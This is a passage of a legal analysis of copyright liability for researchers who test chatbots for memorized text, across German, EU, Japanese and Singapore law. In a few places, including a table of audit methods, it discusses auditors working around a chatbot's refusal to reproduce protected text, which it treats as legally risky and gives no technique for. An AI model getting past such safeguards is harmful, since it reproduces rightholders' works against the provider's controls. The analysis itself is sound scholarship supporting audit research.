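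The Munich court took the opposite view in both cases. In *GEMA v OpenAI* it held OpenAI responsible because the company controlled the process. In *Suno* it held that users who enter open-ended prompts merely trigger an output whose content depends on the provider's training and infrastructure. The court distinguished Suno from a recording device, where the user makes the copy, and from a passive sales platform. It also refused to apply the German private-copying exception because the copier was a commercial company.

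Szpunar reaches a more qualified conclusion about chatbots that retrieve news articles. According to Cornelißen, he would hold the provider responsible if its business model includes reusing the articles or if it does not take the precautions expected of a careful operator.

Meese reports that the court in *GEMA v OpenAI* said control can pass to a user who "provoked" an output, although GEMA's simple requests had not done so. This reservation is important for auditors because an extraction attempt is deliberate by definition, and some methods take far more effort than asking for a song's chorus.

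### Does laborious prompting make the auditor the copier?

There is a reasonable case that a university team that extracts protected text from a chatbot is responsible for the resulting copy. The team chooses a passage and sends the words that precede it to get the protected text back. It may repeat the request thousands of times, which an ordinary reader would not do. If the chatbot refuses and the team gets around the refusal, the team has overridden the control over output that made the provider responsible in the Munich case. A provider could argue that normal use of its product would not have produced the page.

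The reply is that persistent prompting doesn't supply the text a model outputs, such as the 6,658 nearly verbatim words of *Harry Potter* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced. The court used similar reasoning in *Suno*. According to Conventus Law, it counted a prompt as steering only if the wording contains judgements or hints that push the model towards the output the user wants. Repeating the same prompt doesn't qualify, because it changes neither the input nor the weights and so leaves the odds of each output unchanged.

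The court also treated GEMA's prompts as open-ended, even though they contained complete lyrics. The claim concerned only the music, and lyrics affect where the stresses fall but leave the composer free to choose the melody. An auditor could argue that a prompt containing the opening of a passage is also open-ended, but the first half of a sentence limits the second half far more than lyrics limit a melody.

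Neither judgment dealt with most of the methods that auditors use. The table applies the court's reasoning to them.

| Method | What the auditor supplies | Who probably made the output |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a text by its title | The title | The provider, as in *GEMA v OpenAI* |
| Repeating an identical prompt | Nothing new after the first try | The provider, as in *Suno* |
| Asking for the continuation of a passage | About 37 words of the book | Probably the provider, if the opening doesn't dictate the rest |
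| Giving summaries and correcting mistakes | Plot details and repeated hints | Uncertain, because the hints push towards a particular text |
| Working around a refusal | Instructions that defeat a safeguard | Uncertain, with the strongest argument against the auditor |
| Pasting in a sentence and asking for it back | The whole sentence | The auditor |

Methods near the bottom of the table are generally also weaker evidence, because the auditor has supplied more of the result. The main exception is working around a refusal, since an instruction to ignore a safeguard contains none of the novel. It can expose the auditor to legal risk without making the match less convincing. It makes sense to try the simplest prompt first and record it, because a match at that stage helps with both evidence and responsibility.

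The number of tries did matter for one part of the *Suno* judgment. GEMA claimed that Suno had made the songs available to the public, which requires that people can access a work when they choose. The court rejected this claim because a user might have to enter the same prompt 176 times. It held instead that Suno had infringed a broader right of communication to the public by offering a model that kept the songs ready for retrieval, even if nobody retrieved them.

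A finding that the provider lacked control wouldn't automatically make the auditor an infringer. Conventus Law suggests that a provider whose model produces protected works only in response to steering would instead face the legal test for intermediaries, which depends on whether it played a central role and acted intentionally. An exception might also protect the auditor. In the Munich cases, the person entering the prompts was acting for GEMA, which managed the rights in the songs and was unlikely to complain about its own copying. The cases therefore give little guidance on the liability of the university team, which has no such relationship with the novelists.

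### The auditor's own files

Even if the provider made the output, the team makes another copy when it saves that output. The team decides what to keep, where and for how long, so it can't attribute this copy to the provider. It can't attribute the scans or the passages it puts into its prompts to the provider either.

These scans contain most of the text copied in the audit. If the 100 novels are about as long as the first *Harry Potter* book, roughly 80,000 words each, the scans contain 8 million words. Perfect answers to all 20,000 prompts would add only 740,000 words. Even if the team fully won the argument that someone else made the output, it would still need an exception for more than nine-tenths of the text on its disks.

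If weights can contain a copy of a novel, as the Munich court held, then an auditor who downloads an open-weight model arguably reproduces the novel on their own computer before testing begins. Under the English court's reasoning in *Getty*, the download makes no such copy if the model stores no works. Auditors of proprietary models don't make this copy, because the weights stay on the provider's servers.

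### Why providers have reason to resist audits

An audit can change a provider's legal position without changing the model. Under the Munich court's approach, one matching output can show that the provider holds an unauthorised copy. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the order against Suno forbids the company to store the six works in the model "as parameters or other data structures". Blocking the songs in the output would not satisfy that part of the order.

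An audit may have effects beyond the works tested. The Munich court also applied US law to Suno's training in the United States and rejected the company's fair use defence. It distinguished two US rulings in favour of AI companies, *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, because the training material in those cases had not reappeared in the outputs. An audit that finds training material in a model's outputs could therefore weaken a provider's fair use defence. The court also cited memorization research when it considered, as an alternative basis for liability, whether Suno had acted intentionally.

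Under the functional approach, an auditor's method could affect whether a court finds a copy in a model. Suppose a book is very difficult to extract until a researcher publishes a simple prompt that works. A court applying Lemley and Cooper's test could then find a copy where it would have found none before, even though the model's weights are the same. This gives providers a reason to restrict extraction research as well as extraction itself.

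If the Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's standard of a careful operator, a provider that receives an auditor's findings and does nothing will have trouble showing that it took proper precautions. Ahmed and colleagues gave the four companies 90 days' notice, which gave them time to fix the problem but also meant that none of them could claim it hadn't been told.

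## The EU exceptions applied to an audit

The university team needs a legal basis for at least three sets of copies: its scans of the 100 novels, the opening lines in its prompts, and the answers it saves. In the EU, the obvious candidates are the two text and data mining exceptions in *Directive (EU) 2019/790* on copyright in the digital single market (the CDSM Directive). Article 3 is for research organisations, libraries, museums and archives. Article 4 is for anyone, but rightholders can opt out of it. Member states had to write both exceptions into national law, and Germany put them in sections 60d and 44b of its Copyright Act.

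Both articles permit reproduction and "extraction" as database law uses the term. Neither permits making a work available to the public, so the team would need another legal basis, such as the right to quote, to publish the three excerpts.

### Is an audit text and data mining?

The directive defines text and data mining as the use of "any automated analytical technique" to examine digital text and data and produce information from them. Patterns, trends and correlations are only examples of that information.

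The audit of 100 novels fits this wording quite well. The team's software compares 20,000 answers with the scans, which is automated analysis. The answers and the scans are both digital text, and German law expressly includes digitised works. The comparison produces a match rate for each novel, which is new information.

A smaller audit may have more trouble qualifying as text and data mining. A journalist who types the first lines of ten novels into a chatbot and checks the answers against the paperbacks by eye hasn't used an automated analytical technique. Although the chatbot is automated, it generates text rather than analysing it.

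The most useful case law comes from a lawsuit that the photographer Robert Kneschke brought against LAION, a German non-profit association, over one of his pictures. LAION's free dataset for training image generators covers more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and texts, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) explains that the dataset contains links rather than the pictures themselves, but LAION had to download the pictures, including Kneschke's, to build it. Software then checked whether each picture matched its description.

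The Regional Court of Hamburg rejected the claim on 27 September 2024. It treated the check as mining because finding out whether a picture matches a text means looking for a correlation. The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending before the Federal Court of Justice.

An audit involves much the same check, but it compares a chatbot's answer with a page of a novel instead of a picture with a caption. However, the 2024 ruling dealt only with preparing training data, as Pesch notes in *The case of LAION* (2025). The court didn't consider what a researcher may do with a finished model.

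The first of two serious objections to treating extraction as mining is that the auditor wants the author's sentences. A linguist who mines 10,000 novels for the spread of a slang word has no use for the rest of the text, whereas an auditor prompts a chatbot to make it produce the text. The Munich court reasoned similarly in *GEMA v OpenAI* when it refused to extend the exception to lyrics that remained in the model. The reply is that the audit team already owns the novels it is testing for and wants the chatbot's answers only to count the matches.

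The definition places no limit on what the information may be about. It therefore doesn't support the other objection, which is that the exceptions are for people who want to study the works they copy, while the auditor is studying a model. LAION, too, wanted to know whether captions were accurate and had no interest in Kneschke's photograph itself. The objection is stronger for the prompts, because nobody analyses the 37 words that the team sends to the provider. Their only function is to make the model continue the text.

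No court has decided whether an extraction audit counts as text and data mining. The arguments are stronger for some of the team's acts than for others.

| Act | Argument that it is mining | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Making reference texts | The software can't compare anything without them | Little, if the team acquired the books lawfully |
| Querying | The prompts collect the material for analysis | Nobody analyses the prompts themselves |
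| Causing an output | The output is the material for analysis | The auditor is trying to obtain the author's expression |
| Storing the output | The software needs the answers to count matches | Article 4 allows storage only while the mining requires it |
| Sharing and publishing | None under the directive, if the text reaches the public | The exceptions cover copying only |

If the provider is responsible for the output, as the Munich court held for simple prompts, the audit team doesn't need an exception for generating it, which is the act least likely to count as text and data mining.

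### What Szpunar's Opinion adds

Szpunar took a broad view of the mining exception in *Like Company v Google*, although the case gave him little reason to discuss it. Like Company runs Hungarian news websites that earn money from advertising. In July 2023 one of them reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article, naming both the website and the subject. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini described a pool measuring 25 by 15 metres, with a depth of 5 metres and a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. The article mentioned no pool, and one of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres, not 1,000.

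This is very poor evidence of training because the user asked for a summary instead of the original wording, supplied the topic in the prompt, and used a chatbot that could search the web. Szpunar called the training questions hypothetical partly for lack of evidence. He presumed that Gemini had used the articles to answer users' queries, which suggests live retrieval rather than memory. Before him, Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had called the link to training "spurious at best", and the European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had urged the Court of Justice to be cautious because the facts were so unclear.

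In Szpunar's view, Article 4 generally permits developers to copy protected works to train a language model. He accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce its revenue, as Schrepel shows in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026). But he also considered that licensing works one by one would carry considerable transaction costs.

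An auditor can build on this, because it seems odd to forbid a university to copy 100 works to count matches if a company may copy millions to make a commercial product. The audit is unlikely to cost novelists much licensing income, and the team would face the same transaction costs if it had to negotiate over every book. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can argue that training is meant to extract patterns and that memorization is an accident, while an extraction audit succeeds only when the model reproduces protected sentences.

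The argument also rests on an Opinion, which is not binding according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, held a hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm that represents Google. It has not yet given judgment.

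### Who can rely on Article 3

Under the directive, a research organisation is a university, a research institute or another body whose main goal is scientific research, or teaching that includes such research. It must work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It doesn't qualify if a company has a decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

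The university team meets these conditions easily. LAION is a more informative example because it isn't a university and its dataset is valuable to industry. Hogan Lovells reports that the Higher Regional Court accepted that LAION, as a non-commercial association set up for AI research, could use section 60d. The Regional Court had relied on the fact that LAION gave the dataset away and intended it to help other researchers. Kneschke pointed to LAION's links with AI companies, but the court didn't find that any company had both decisive influence and preferential access.

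The courts also took a generous view of what counts as research. They accepted a dataset that was only raw material from which others might later learn, even though some of them would be building commercial products. D Young & Co's *Robert Kneschke v LAION eV* describes the first ruling as a wide interpretation of "scientific purposes". An audit has a better claim, because its match rates are findings in themselves. And since later commercial use didn't count against the dataset, the team shouldn't lose its protection if a novelist later cites the published results in a lawsuit. Its position would be weaker if a law firm had commissioned the tests to prepare that lawsuit, because the purpose would then be to win a case.

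A research body can accept industry funding and still rely on Article 3. The directive's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, refer to companies that control a research body, for example as shareholders or members. Paying for part of an audit does not give a publisher that control. If the publisher owned the research institute and saw the results before anyone else, Article 3 would not apply.

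Many of the people who might want to audit a model are left out.

| Auditor | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| University team | Yes, for scientific research | Yes, unless the rightholder has opted out |
| Non-profit devoted mainly to research | Yes | Same |
| Academic without an institution | Not under the directive; yes in Germany, if the work is non-commercial | Same |
| Campaigning organisation | Usually not, because research isn't its main goal | Same |
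| Newspaper or freelance journalist | Usually not | Same |
| Commercial auditing company | No | Same |

Germany extends the exception to individual researchers, which the directive does not require. In other member states, a journalist or campaigner could propose an audit to a university. The directive's recitals allow research organisations to work with private partners and use their tools, but the university would have to carry out the research rather than just lend its name.

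Article 3 also suits audits because it lets the team retain its copies for scientific research, including to verify results, as long as it stores them with an appropriate level of security. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* (2019) explains that empirical research generally depends on data remaining available for others to check. This is especially true of research on commercial chatbots, because companies withdraw old models.

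Section 60d lets German researchers share the copies with a limited group for joint research, and with individual outsiders for checking the quality of the work. The access must end when the joint research or the checking does. Rightholders get no special payment for the mining because the directive's drafters expected it to do them minimal harm.

### Can an auditor lawfully reach a novel through a chatbot?

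Both exceptions require the auditor to have lawful access to the work. Lawful access includes subscriptions, open-access licences and "content that is freely available online", as Kluwer Copyright Blog notes. The team's printed novels also qualify because the team owns them.

A pirated file would not qualify. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar, in his discussion of training, excludes obviously illegal sources such as piracy sites and shadow libraries, which are large online collections of unlicensed books. A European team that wanted to repeat the study of 200 titles from Books3 should therefore buy the books, even if scanning them would take a few months instead of the few minutes needed to download the collection.

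The chatbot's answers are a harder case because the team's valid account gives it lawful access to the service, but not necessarily to the novels inside the model. If the provider trained on pirated copies and the model now holds an infringing copy of a novel, the team would be reproducing the novel from an unlawful source. The Court of Justice has been strict about such sources elsewhere in copyright law. In *ACI Adam* (2014), it held that the exception for private copying doesn't cover copies from unlawful sources. In *Stichting Brein v Wullems* (2017), it took the same approach to the temporary copies that a media player makes while streaming films from illegal websites.

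If judges applied this approach to mining, stronger evidence against the provider would weaken the auditor's own legal position. The team can't avoid the problem by first checking whether the model contains the novel, because that is what they are running the audit to find out.

An auditor can reasonably argue that a major commercial chatbot, unlike a pirate site, isn't an obviously illegal source. Companies and governments use it openly, and courts disagree about whether a model can be an infringing copy. The argument is weaker once a court has ruled against that particular model.

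Owning the book may satisfy the access condition in Article 3, which covers works to which research organisations "have lawful access". A work is distinct from any copy of it, so *Sandman Slim* is the same novel in a paperback or in a chatbot's answer. On this reading, a team that owns the paperback has lawful access to the work and may make further copies for mining, including copies that come from the chatbot.

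*ACI Adam* weighs against the ownership argument, because the Court considered where the copy came from and didn't ask whether the person also owned a copy of the work. But the Court's main worry was that copying from unlawful sources would encourage piracy and replace lawful sales. An auditor who has already bought the novel and keeps the matching passages in a locked folder does neither. The ownership argument is probably the better one for audits, but no court has tested it.

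Even if it succeeds, it covers only what the auditor owns. A chatbot may answer with a passage from a different book, or from a translation the team never bought. The problem is greatest for open-weight models, because downloading one may reproduce thousands of memorized books, and owning 100 novels would cover very few of them.

The team can strengthen its legal position by acquiring the books before it sends the first prompt and deleting long passages from books it doesn't own. Szpunar's condition of lawful access rules out circumventing technical protection measures, so an answer obtained by bypassing a safeguard may be harder to defend than one the chatbot gave on request.

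### Article 4 and rights reservations

Article 4 is not limited to certain types of organisation and permits commercial mining, so it is the natural choice for journalists, campaigners and companies. But its conditions are stricter. Auditors may keep copies only for as long as they need them for the mining, and German law requires them to delete the copies afterwards. A newspaper that kept copies to defend its findings two years later would need to argue that checking the analysis is still part of the mining.

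The more important condition is that the rightholder has not reserved the right to mine the work. For works online, the rightholder must express this reservation, commonly called an opt-out, in a suitable way, such as in machine-readable form.

Courts have disagreed about whether an opt-out written in ordinary language counts as machine-readable. Kneschke's photograph came from an agency whose website prohibited automated downloading in ordinary English. In 2024 the Regional Court suggested, without deciding the point, that this might be enough. The Higher Regional Court held the opt-out invalid because it wasn't machine-readable, as Westphal and Preiss reported in *German photographer loses appeal; court rules Laion's scraping met copyright rules* (2025). The judges allowed a further appeal, according to heise online's *AI Training*.

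Szpunar takes a position between the two. He accepts robots.txt, a file listing what automated visitors may collect from a website, and Google-Extended, a setting specific to Google's AI models. He also accepts terms of use written in ordinary language if current crawlers can interpret them reliably. Language models are good at interpreting such terms, so a notice that was ineffective when LAION downloaded the photograph in 2021 might be effective today.

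These rules don't settle whether Article 4 allows someone to scan a printed novel. The recitals allow rightholders to reserve their rights offline in other ways, including by contract or unilateral declaration. In 2024 Penguin Random House changed its copyright pages to reserve its books from the text and data mining exception, citing Article 4. A journalist who buys a new printing with this notice can't rely on Article 4 to scan it. It is less clear whether they could rely on it to scan a ten-year-old copy without the notice, particularly if the publisher has announced the reservation on its website.

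### When an opt-out blocks the audit

A rightholder who opts out has an interest in knowing whether AI companies have complied. An audit could provide evidence, but the opt-out also removes the legal basis on which a journalist would conduct one. An opt-out on a novel's copyright page applies both to a company that wants to train a model on the novel and to a reporter investigating whether it did.

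If the company ignored the opt-out, Article 4 didn't cover its copying. Any copy left in the model may therefore be infringing, and the provider can question whether the reporter had lawful access through it.

If a single novelist wants an audit, the rightholder can simply give the auditor permission. Permission is much harder to get for an audit of 100 novels, because the auditor would have to identify and contact every rightholder, and some would refuse or not reply. The remaining sample might be misleading, since publishers with licensing deals could have their own reasons for declining. Restricting the audit to novels without an opt-out would be worse still, because it would exclude every book that could show a broken promise to respect opt-outs.

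According to Cornelißen, Szpunar says rightholders can check compliance using the summary of training content that the AI Act requires. But the provider writes that summary, and it is too general to establish compliance for a single novel. An audit is useful because it doesn't depend on the provider's account.

Rightholders could avoid most of the difficulty with narrower wording that reserves the right to train AI models without forbidding every other kind of mining. Google-Extended is already targeted, and Cornelißen mentions a new robots.txt signal against AI training that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to observe. An auditor who compares text without training a model could still use a novel available online with only a training opt-out. Publishers that reserve the whole exception, as Penguin Random House does, could add a sentence that permits audits.

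Article 3 has no opt-out, so the paradox doesn't affect the university team. When a novel carries a full reservation and its publisher won't cooperate, a research organisation may be the only outside auditor that can use a mining exception, apart from the individual researchers Germany also covers.

### Temporary copies and the older research exception

If a court decided that extraction isn't mining, the team would have to rely on exceptions in Directive 2001/29/EC, the InfoSoc Directive, which harmonised the main rights and exceptions across the EU. Those exceptions remain available because the EU provided in 2019 that existing exceptions should continue to apply, including to text and data mining.

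Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive exempts temporary copies that are transient or incidental. They must form an essential part of a technological process, have no independent economic significance, and serve only to transmit a work through a network or enable a lawful use of it. The Court of Justice has accepted that the screen and browser cache copies made when someone reads a website meet these conditions. An auditor who views a chatbot's answer without saving it has a similar argument, subject to the doubts about unlawful sources.

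The exception for temporary copies helps little with saved files. In *Infopaq* (2009), a Danish company scanned newspaper articles, converted them to text, searched for keywords, and printed each keyword with the five words on either side. The printouts weren't temporary, because nothing deleted them automatically. The Court of Justice held that even an 11-word extract can be a reproduction if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. The team's prompts are more than three times as long.

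The Hamburg court also rejected this defence in the LAION case, as Pukas and Nordemann reported in *German Regional Court (Landgericht) of Hamburg paves the way* (2024). LAION had deleted the photograph after checking it, but only because it had programmed its software to do so, and the download was a separate, deliberate step.

An auditor could design a test to fit Article 5(1). The software would receive an answer, count the matching words in working memory, record the score and immediately discard the text. After the Hamburg ruling, a German court might not accept even this design. Discarding the text would also leave sceptical readers with nothing to check. The scans would still need another exception because the team uses them for weeks.

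Article 5(3)(a) is more promising. It lets member states create an exception for scientific research, as long as the researcher names the source where possible and the non-commercial purpose justifies the extent of the use. The exception can cover making a work available as well as copying it, and the copying doesn't have to serve an automated analysis. Unlike the mining exceptions, it is optional, so the rules vary by country.

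Germany's version, section 60c of its Copyright Act, lets researchers copy up to 75% of a work for their own research and share up to 15% with a limited group or with people who check the quality of the research. For an 80,000-word novel, these limits are 60,000 and 12,000 words. The 200 test passages from each novel total about 14,800 words, including prompts and expected continuations, so the team could keep all of them for its own use but share only about 160 with reviewers. It could not scan the whole novel, so the comparison would have to use three-quarters of the book.

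Section 60c can apply even if the publisher has opted out of mining, and it doesn't require the researcher to belong to an institution. A reporter might argue that a systematic audit with a published method is scientific research. But the work also has to be non-commercial, which will be hard to show if a newspaper pays for the investigation and puts the results behind a paywall.

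## The exceptions in Japan and Singapore applied to an audit

Japan and Singapore do not reserve their broadest exceptions for research organisations or let rightholders opt out of them, so journalists and campaigners who want to audit a model avoid two obstacles they would face in the EU. Japan's exception depends mainly on why someone uses a work, while Singapore's also depends on where the copy came from and who else receives it. The condition about who receives the copy creates a difficulty for auditors, because they have to send pieces of each novel to the company that runs the chatbot.

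### Japan's rule on "enjoyment"

Ueno's *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* describes Japan's text and data mining exception of 2009 as the first in the world. In 2018 the legislature replaced it with a broader provision, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act. In the government's English translation (Japanese Law Translation, *Copyright Act*, 1970), Article 30-4 lets people use a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" if their purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it nor to let someone else enjoy them. The article doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

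The article lists three examples of use without enjoyment. The first is testing technology for recording or otherwise using works. The second is data analysis, which includes comparing, classifying or statistically analysing the language, sounds or images in a large number of works or a large volume of other data. The third is computer processing in which no human perceives the expression. Any other use qualifies if enjoyment isn't the purpose.

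The audit of 100 novels fits the data analysis example well, because the team's software compares the novels' language with 20,000 answers. A journalist who tests a single novel may not be analysing a large number of works, but can rely on the general rule instead, as can the journalist who checks ten paperbacks against a chatbot's answers by eye. Ueno notes that the 2018 amendment extended Japan's exception to analysis without a computer, which the EU's definition of mining probably excludes.

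Ueno considers the Japanese exception more robust than those of other countries. It doesn't restrict who does the analysis or why, and it doesn't require lawful access. On this reading, a team in Tokyo could repeat the study of 200 books from Books3 without buying them first. This would be risky, though, because a novelist could argue that using pirated files of books that are on sale is unreasonably prejudicial.

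### Does anyone enjoy the recovered text?

The Act's definitions don't include "enjoy", but it would be odd to apply the word to a program that counts matching words. Scanning, prompting and scoring don't require anyone to follow the story.

Someone will probably read a few of the answers to check that the software scored them correctly. Those answers then fall outside the example about processing that no human perceives, but the reader's purpose is still to check a measurement. Under Article 49, however, anyone who uses a copy made under Article 30-4 for enjoyment counts as having reproduced the work and needs permission or another exception. This would apply to a doctoral student who borrowed one of the scans to read for pleasure. A sensible team would keep the scans in a format that suits the software and record who opens them.

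A novelist could object that the auditor deliberately makes a chatbot reproduce the novel's wording. That objection has some support in the official guidance on AI.

### The 2024 guidance on mixed purposes

A subcommittee under Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published its *General Understanding on AI and Copyright* in March 2024, after receiving 24,938 public comments. Copyright Agency's *Japan Copyright Office on AI and Copyright* (2024) describes the subcommittee's members, who included Ueno, as legal scholars, lawyers, judges and other experts. The *General Understanding* is guidance, so courts can interpret the Act differently.

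The subcommittee's most important point for an auditor is that Article 30-4 doesn't apply if the purpose of using a work includes enjoyment as well as analysis. Its example is a developer who analyses certain works by further training an existing model on them, but also intends the model to output all or part of their original expression.

An extraction auditor wants the same kind of output. Ueno's explanation of the guidance strengthens the novelist's objection. A separate provision of the Act, Article 47-5, covers showing small parts of works alongside the results of an analysis. Ueno therefore finds it understandable that the subcommittee would apply only Article 47-5 where a developer plans to output the works. If a court took the same approach to audits, a test that recovered most of a novel would probably not be covered, because Article 47-5 permits only minor use.

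Article 30-4 probably does cover the audit. The guidance deals with developers who train models whose output people will read, whereas the auditor trains nothing and sends the output to a scoring program. Article 30-4 depends on whether the purpose is enjoyment of the work, and showing protected wording on a screen doesn't establish that purpose. Ueno also reports a more permissive view among Japanese experts, that data analysis never involves enjoyment because the Act lists it as an example of use without enjoyment.

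The argument is weaker if the team plans from the start to show readers parts of the recovered text. Keeping the measurement separate from the choice of excerpts would help, as would publishing no more text than Article 47-5 allows.

### What a match means for the provider in Japan

The guidance also affects how a Japanese court might use an audit's results. According to Ueno, overlap between a model's output and the works it was trained on doesn't ordinarily show that the developer had a purpose of enjoyment during training, but the overlap may count as one factor if it happens "remarkably frequently". The subcommittee added "remarkably" to a December 2023 draft after Ueno warned that companies might otherwise feel obliged to prevent even frequent overlap.

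A high match rate is therefore relevant to whether Article 30-4 covered the provider's training, but it doesn't directly measure what the guidance describes, because the team chooses prompts likely to produce a novel's text. If 60 of 200 such prompts succeed, the match rate is 30%, yet ordinary users might see the text in far fewer than one conversation in a thousand. An auditor who wants to estimate how often ordinary users see the text would also need to test prompts that resemble normal use.

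In Japan, an output infringes copyright only if it meets the requirements of similarity and dependence. Similarity means that the output shares the earlier work's original expression, not just its ideas or style. Dependence means that the output derives from that work rather than being created independently. Under the guidance, a court would generally presume dependence if the model was trained on the work, even if the user had never heard of it. The presumption might not hold if technical safeguards ensured that the model could not generate the work's expression, but a successful extraction would be good evidence that they did not.

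The auditor would also struggle to deny dependence, because the novel is open on the next screen. If a court held the team responsible for the output, the team would have to rely on Article 30-4.

### When an audit could harm the rightholder

Even without enjoyment, the team loses the exception if its use unreasonably prejudices the copyright owner. The clearest example is copying a database that was organised for data analysis and put on sale. If a publisher sells researchers a searchable collection of 5,000 novels, copying it without paying would deprive the publisher of the sale it made the database for.

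The subcommittee applied similar reasoning to websites. If a publisher lets people read its articles on a website but sells access to an organised database of them through an API, Article 30-4 may not cover copying the articles from the website to avoid the fee. It also may not cover copying that gets around technical measures against AI training, if those measures and the publisher's past dealings suggest that it plans to sell such a database.

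Ueno stresses that in both cases the prejudice concerns the copyright in the database, not in each article. A database has its own copyright only if its maker was creative in selecting or arranging the contents. A team that chooses its own 100 novels and scans the paperbacks hasn't copied anyone's selection, even if all 100 also appear in the publisher's collection.

In July 2024 the Agency followed the guidance with a checklist. In it, the Agency advised rightholders that they could legally prevent unauthorised training on their published works by having them sold as part of a database for AI training. Ueno fears that this advice will mislead them, because the database copyright doesn't let an author forbid analysis of an individual work. Selling a database is therefore a poor substitute for the EU opt-out.

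The subcommittee also disagreed about training a model on a single creator's works to produce large amounts of material in the same style. The conventional view is that imitating a style doesn't prejudice an interest that copyright protects, but several members thought lost demand could be enough. An audit of one novelist's books should be acceptable on either view, because a table of match rates is not a substitute for the novelist's work.

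### Short excerpts under Article 47-5

Article 47-5 allows people who analyse data by computer and provide the results to others to include minor parts of the works. Ueno takes the standard example, a plagiarism-detection service, from a commentary on the Act. The service digitises many articles and books, compares them with a new article, and reports how much of the text matches. It can also display the matching passages from the earlier works.

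The university team does something very similar, using the chatbot's answer instead of the new article. Its three short excerpts serve the same purpose as the matching passages that the service displays.

The excerpts must be incidental to the results and minor in proportion to the work. A continuation of 37 words is surely minor, at about 0.05% of an 80,000-word novel. The longest stretch of *Harry Potter* that Ahmed and colleagues recovered from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 6,658 words, which would be about 8% of an 80,000-word book. An excerpt that long would be difficult to defend and would tell readers little that a shorter one could not.

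The article also requires that the work already be public, so it wouldn't cover excerpts from a novelist's unpublished drafts. The person providing the results must meet standards set by Cabinet Order and must not know that the work reached the public through infringement. The use must not unreasonably prejudice the owner. Finally, the analysis must help people make use of works by creating new knowledge or information. A plagiarism checker evidently does this. An auditor could argue that match rates help authors and AI companies negotiate licences, but a court might find the connection too remote.

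Article 47-5 also permits copying in preparation for the minor use, subject to its own conditions. The team could therefore have a second basis for its scans if a court decides that the plan to publish excerpts rules out Article 30-4. This basis is less useful for a test meant to recover a whole novel, because the team would have to explain why preparing three short excerpts required so much output.

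### Singapore's exception for computational data analysis

Singapore's Parliament passed a new Copyright Act on 13 September 2021 (Singapore Statutes Online). Sections 243 and 244 permit copying for "computational data analysis", in the same wording as Parliament of Singapore's *Copyright Bill* (2021). Under section 243, such analysis includes using a computer program to identify, extract and analyse information from a work, and using the work as an example to improve a program, such as training software on images to recognise images.

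An audit fits the first form because the team's program compares the words of each novel with the chatbot's answers. The definition doesn't require a large number of works, so it can cover a test of one novel. The list of forms isn't exhaustive, so the definition could also cover an audit that fits neither form exactly.

During the parliamentary debate, the minister responsible for the Bill described computational data analysis as treating works as data points, without using their expressive nature. A novelist could quote this against an auditor who tries to recover whole paragraphs. Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) convincingly answers that the Act contains no such limit, and that Singapore's courts don't let a minister's speech override clear statutory wording. Word choice and word order are part of how an author expresses ideas,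 so a program that could not use them would be unable to analyse most literature, and certainly unable to compare a chatbot's answer with a novel.

Under section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act, the team must make its copies for computational data analysis, or to prepare works for it, and must not use them for anything else. A doctoral student who read one of the scans for pleasure would break this condition. A court would probably judge the team's purpose objectively, by what the team does with the files. Commercial analysis is allowed, so an auditing company could sell its match rates. The team may also store and keep the copies, and the section sets no deadline for deleting them.

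### Does a prompt supply a copy to the provider?

Section 244 also forbids the person who makes a copy from supplying it to anyone else, except for verifying the results of the analysis or for collaborative research or study related to that analysis.

This condition suits research in which all the texts stay on the researcher's computer, but the university team sends the provider about 37 words of a novel in each prompt. On a literal reading, the team breaks the condition with its first prompt. The provider isn't verifying the results, because there are none yet, and it isn't really collaborating in the research, which it may want to stop.

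The team's simplest reply is that 37 words may be too few to amount to copying a novel, in which case the prompt needs no exception. This argument is weaker for all 200 prompts together, or for much longer prompts like those that recovered most of *Beloved*. The team could also argue that the condition exists to stop people from passing on usable copies of a work, and that scattered fragments are no substitute for a book. If these arguments fail, the Act has a separate fair use exception.

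The academy's analysis of outsourcing suggests that a court could take the condition seriously. Section 244 doesn't expressly allow a business to send works to a specialist for analysis on its behalf, so the academy recommends an amendment to permit this. The change would help a newspaper that hires a laboratory to run an audit. It might not cover prompts, because the chatbot's provider supplies the material for the analysis and doesn't analyse the novel for the newspaper.

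In the meantime, the newspaper could keep the scans on servers it controls and let the laboratory access them there. The academy distinguishes this arrangement from supplying copies. It also notes that breaking a condition of section 244 is not in itself an infringement. The rightholder would still have to show that the team, without owning the copyright or having a licence, did something in Singapore that copyright restricts.

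### Lawful access and broken terms of service

For each copy, the team must have lawful access to the source. The team scans a printed novel it owns, so breaking the chatbot's terms can't make its access to the novel unlawful. The condition matters for the saved answers, because the team copies those from the chatbot.

Section 244 gives two illustrations of unlawful access: getting around a paywall and accessing material in breach of a database's terms of use. An auditor who pays for an account clearly hasn't got around a paywall, but one who uses a stolen password probably fails the lawful-access condition. Asia IP's *Computational data analysis exception in Singapore’s Copyright Act 2021 a game changer* quotes Trina Ha, chief legal counsel of Singapore's intellectual property office, giving the same two examples.

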